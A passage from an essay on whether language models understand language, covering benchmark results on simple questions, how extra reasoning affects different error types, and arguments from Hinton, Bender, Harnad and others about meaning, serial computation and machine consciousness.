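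These findings are good evidence that some models have part of the internal organisation that understanding requires. The Dallas experiment is especially strong evidence because the answer changed correctly when the researchers changed an intermediate fact. None of the findings depends on the operations happening at the same time. A serial computer running the model could first estimate that the sum is near 92 and then work out that it ends in 5, and the model would still answer 95.

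### Where extra steps don't help

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, so nobody can reasonably doubt that AI can perform competently. But the same models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. On a stricter measure, the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, the top five averaged about 86%.

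They then varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. With less reasoning, the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about pictures, such as how many coffee mugs had no steam rising from them. Across all the models, errors in perceiving images caused 73% of the wrong answers.

The Serial Scaling Hypothesis would explain the fall in mathematics, since a model can continue in writing a calculation it can't finish in one pass. More writing doesn't help if the model failed to make out a mug. But extra reasoning also lets a model check its work, so the improvement may not come from serial steps alone. The effect also varies between models. GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell by only 2.5 points when it did less reasoning.

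People showed the opposite pattern. On a larger set of candidate questions, they were most accurate with pictures, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following, at 76%. Since the researchers had chosen these questions to make models fail, only the order of the categories is informative. That order fits the idea that human vision relies on very effective parallel processing and that people find long sequences of steps difficult.

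In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and ignored a detail the researchers had changed. A reader of the council sentence must likewise notice that "advocated" has replaced "feared". Models now handle this famous pair of sentences easily, but it appears in so many texts that a correct answer is weak evidence that they could handle an unfamiliar pair.

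### Whether these models understand

The dispute is now mostly about whether language models have the right internal organisation and whether they consciously grasp meaning, because their performance is rarely at issue.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued in talks in 2025 that language models understand sentences much as people do. He compares words to Lego blocks with thousands of dimensions and flexible shapes. Each word changes shape until it fits the words around it, and on his account understanding consists of fitting them together. This process is a form of constraint satisfaction. It describes attention fairly well, though it is less clear that brains do the same thing. The words must affect one another, but they can do so in turn, as the units of the council network did.

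Beckmann and Queloz also think that models have a kind of understanding, because of what researchers have found inside them. But they consider it very different from human understanding, partly because a model may use several unrelated methods in parallel for one task, as in the addition example. A serial computer running the model would use the same methods, so their point is about having many separate methods, not about running them at the same time. People also mix methods, as when they estimate a sum and then check its last digit, so the difference may be one of degree.

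The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take the opposite view in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, where they describe language models as machines for extruding text. In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people on separate islands. When a bear attacks one of them and that person asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful reply.

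The octopus thought experiment is now a poor guide to performance, because models give useful advice about situations that nobody described to them in training. The underlying concern that words need a connection to things is stronger. Harnad argued similarly in 2025 that a language model lacks the direct contact with objects that gives people's words their meaning. Many models now learn from images as well as text, although seeing a picture is not the same as handling an object. Neither argument concerns the order in which a model's computations run, so if a model lacks meaning because of how it learned, running it on a different kind of processor won't change that.

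Other critics point to mistakes that a person who understood would not make. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues found that leading models defined concepts correctly 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. One model explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the altered puzzles in Kelly and colleagues' test show that they still make some. These mistakes are good evidence that internal organisation can be patchy, but only in particular models, and a model would make the same mistakes on serial or parallel hardware.

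One objection to machine understanding depends on serial computation. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The models solved small puzzles but failed on large ones, even when the researchers gave them the method. With ten disks, the shortest solution has 1,023 moves. Alex Lawsen replied that the models had hit limits on the length of their answers. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models he tried succeeded with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. A person who understands the puzzle perfectly might also slip somewhere in a thousand moves. At most, the original result shows that the models couldn't take enough reliable steps in a row, which is a shortage of serial computation.

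The remaining arguments concern consciousness. Seth's and Tononi's objections apply to language models too, whether they run on one processor or thousands.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2024 that, if global workspace theory is correct, agents built from language models might easily be made conscious, if they aren't already. Such an agent has separate parts for perception, memory and planning, and engineers could connect them through a shared workspace that only a little information can enter at a time. Under the theory, a conscious system needs this kind of bottleneck, so having one shouldn't count against a computer being conscious.

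Schwitzgebel thinks we will soon have AI systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, and that we will not know which theories are right.
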